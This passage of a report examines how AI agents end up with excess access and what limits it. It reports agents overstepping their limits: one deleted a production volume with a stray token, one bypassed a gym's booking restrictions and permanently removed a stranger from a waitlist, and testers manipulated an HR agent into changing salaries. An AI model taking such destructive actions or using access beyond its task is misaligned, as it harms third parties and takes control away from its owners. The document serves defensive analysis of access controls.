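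| A one-hour lifetime for the domain token | Very probably, unless somebody had just created it |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | It would have made the deletion reversible |
| Recent backups that the token could not reach | It would have saved most of the data, but not prevented the outage |

Giving the agent a read-only token for its own task would not have helped, because read/write separation has to cover every credential the agent can reach. Crane could not have made the domain token read-only, since managing domains requires changing them.

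The agent was working in staging, but the domain token probably needed access to production because customers' domains normally lead to the live service. Even with an environment limit, the agent could therefore probably still have used the token to delete the production volume, unless Railway also limited which operations the token allowed.

Expiry would have been more useful here than in the blackmail experiments, because the danger came from a forgotten token. Suppose PocketOS changed its domains once a month and created a one-hour token each time. A working token would then have existed for 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.14%. Expiry would not have helped if the agent had found the token during one of those hours, because the damage took only nine seconds.

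The 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion even with the wrong token in the wrong file, because he noticed it and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. A delay protects much less if nobody is watching, or if the same token can also cancel the delay. Nightly backups in a separate account would have limited the loss to about a day's records instead of three months'.

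Crane also calls for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a message to the owner's phone. Another of his suggestions, requiring the caller to type the volume's name, would be weaker because an agent that can look up the name can type it.

Computing reports that many people blamed PocketOS as well as its suppliers. PocketOS kept a powerful token where an agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. But Crane could not have properly judged the risk of keeping the token there without knowing what it allowed.

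Other software leaves secrets in readable files without the user asking it to. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, stored credentials unencrypted, so any other process on the computer could read them, according to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*. Encrypting the files helps only if the agent cannot use the key. A more dependable protection is to search the files needed for the task for credentials, then run the agent in an isolated environment that contains only those files.

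### The agent that changed salaries

The excess access at PocketOS came from a stray token, while at the software company ServiceNow it came from a tool that the agent was supposed to use. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports on an internal security test in 2025 in which the company's own testers persuaded an agent, built to handle routine human resources requests, to change employees' salaries. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, had described the test to Analytics India Magazine.

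The agent had access to a function that wrote to the salary database, and only its instructions discouraged it from using this function, which it was not meant to do. An agent that answers questions about holiday allowances needs to read the allowances but has no reason to access salaries. Cross therefore recommends approving each function an agent may call rather than a whole programming interface.

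Checking the requester's rights would also have stopped this attack if the testers were posing as ordinary employees, who cannot change their own pay. It would not have stopped a manipulated request from a payroll manager, so the company still has to remove the function.

This is a second-hand account of a test on a company's own system, and ServiceNow sells a product for monitoring agents. The account shows that this kind of manipulation can work but gives no success rate.

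### The gym booking

An agent's owner may also be unable to see its excess access when that access comes from a flaw in someone else's service. In August 2026 an Australian man, whom ABC News called Andrew, said he had asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes and that it had found a way around the gym's restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list, and it removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

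The booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the one who had made it. In a test of this flaw, the agent removed another customer from the list. Andrew asked it to restore the customer, but it lacked the access to do so, and the removal was permanent. Andrew later had the agent write to the software's supplier about the problem.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The evidence comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes that many readers doubted him. In a statement the day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the incident as an example of specification gaming but relied on ABC for the facts. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest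 models from leading developers usually reject such behaviour.

This analysis assumes that Andrew's description of the incident is accurate. Read-only access would have protected the stranger but prevented the agent from booking anything. Limiting the agent's token to Andrew's account would not have helped, because the gym's system let that account cancel other people's reservations. The gym's supplier could have fixed the problem with one server-side check. On Andrew's side, a proxy could have let the agent cancel only bookings it had made for him.

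The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that people approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. Approval would have worked here only if the request had shown that the booking belonged to somebody else. The agency also warns online services that agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale. For years, a service could avoid trouble despite a missing check if few customers had the skill or patience to find it, but agents make this less safe to rely on.

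### How common excess access is

Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. A GitHub workflow is a list of automatic steps, such as testing a program whenever somebody changes its code. Workflows are ordinary scripts, so the figure does not directly measure AI agents' access. But a script's steps are written in advance, which makes its needs much easier to determine than an agent's. If nearly all of these workflows still had too much access, owners of agents are unlikely to do better without different tools or defaults.

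Parkinson and colleagues also cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Rare needs, such as an administrator having to restore a backup once in five years, may justify some unused permissions but are unlikely to account for the other 99%.

The best figures on agents themselves come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reported in October 2026. His article relies on an Illumio executive to interpret the results, so it is safest to treat the survey as linked to a vendor with an interest in the problem looking serious.

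| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Let AI take actions that needed human approval a year earlier | 70% |
| Had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| Had an agent connect to a system without security approval | About 25% |
| Had an agent reach data it should not have seen | About 25% |
| Had an agent start an action that nobody had approved | About 25% |
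| Deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| Said they could see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |

These figures are shares of organisations, so they do not show how likely a particular agent is to exceed its scope. A company with 500 agents is more likely to have had an incident than a company with two. "Warning sign" is also a loose category. However, about half of the respondents could not audit everything their agents did, so some may have had incidents without knowing.

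The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least popular answer, although most had agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most popular answers, and PocketOS had also relied on such instructions.

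### What narrow access costs

Owners have practical reasons for granting too much access. A narrow grant blocks some legitimate work, as it did on 23% of tasks when Noyan tested a strict classifier. Parkinson and colleagues note that narrow grants also move the burden to users, who are likely to approve broad increases in access to make progress. An owner who starts with very tight limits may therefore end up with looser ones than an owner who starts with moderate limits and seldom has to change them.

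Policies also need maintenance. A company with 30 agents that each use four systems has 120 sets of permissions to keep up to date, and a new tool or a redesigned service can make any of them wrong. Cross reports that Casey advises treating changes to an agent's configuration like changes to production software, with a named owner, documented tests and formal approval before deployment. That is sensible for an agent that can reach salary records, but a small firm may not have the staff to do it for every agent. Such a firm would do better to concentrate on the few agents that can delete data or move money.

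The pressure to widen an agent's access is hard to resist because the benefit is immediate, while the harm may never come or may fall on somebody else. An employee whose agent is stuck is losing time, and a broader permission solves her problem at once. At PocketOS, much of the harm fell on car rental companies that had never used the agent, and in the gym case it fell on a stranger in a queue.

Owners can reduce this pressure by making narrow access the easiest kind to grant. According to Abdelwahab, Railway customers who took the easiest route to a token got one that allowed more than the job needed. A provider could instead start each new token with no rights and have the customer add them, stating plainly what each right permits, including deletion.

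An owner can also set every permission added after an error to expire, for example after a week. If nobody acts, the agent then loses the permission, instead of keeping it as usually happens now. This will sometimes interrupt work. For example, a monthly report might fail because its permission expired after the previous run. Renewing the permission for that one job takes a few minutes if the person who can approve it is available. If that person is often unavailable, colleagues will soon ask for a permission that never expires.
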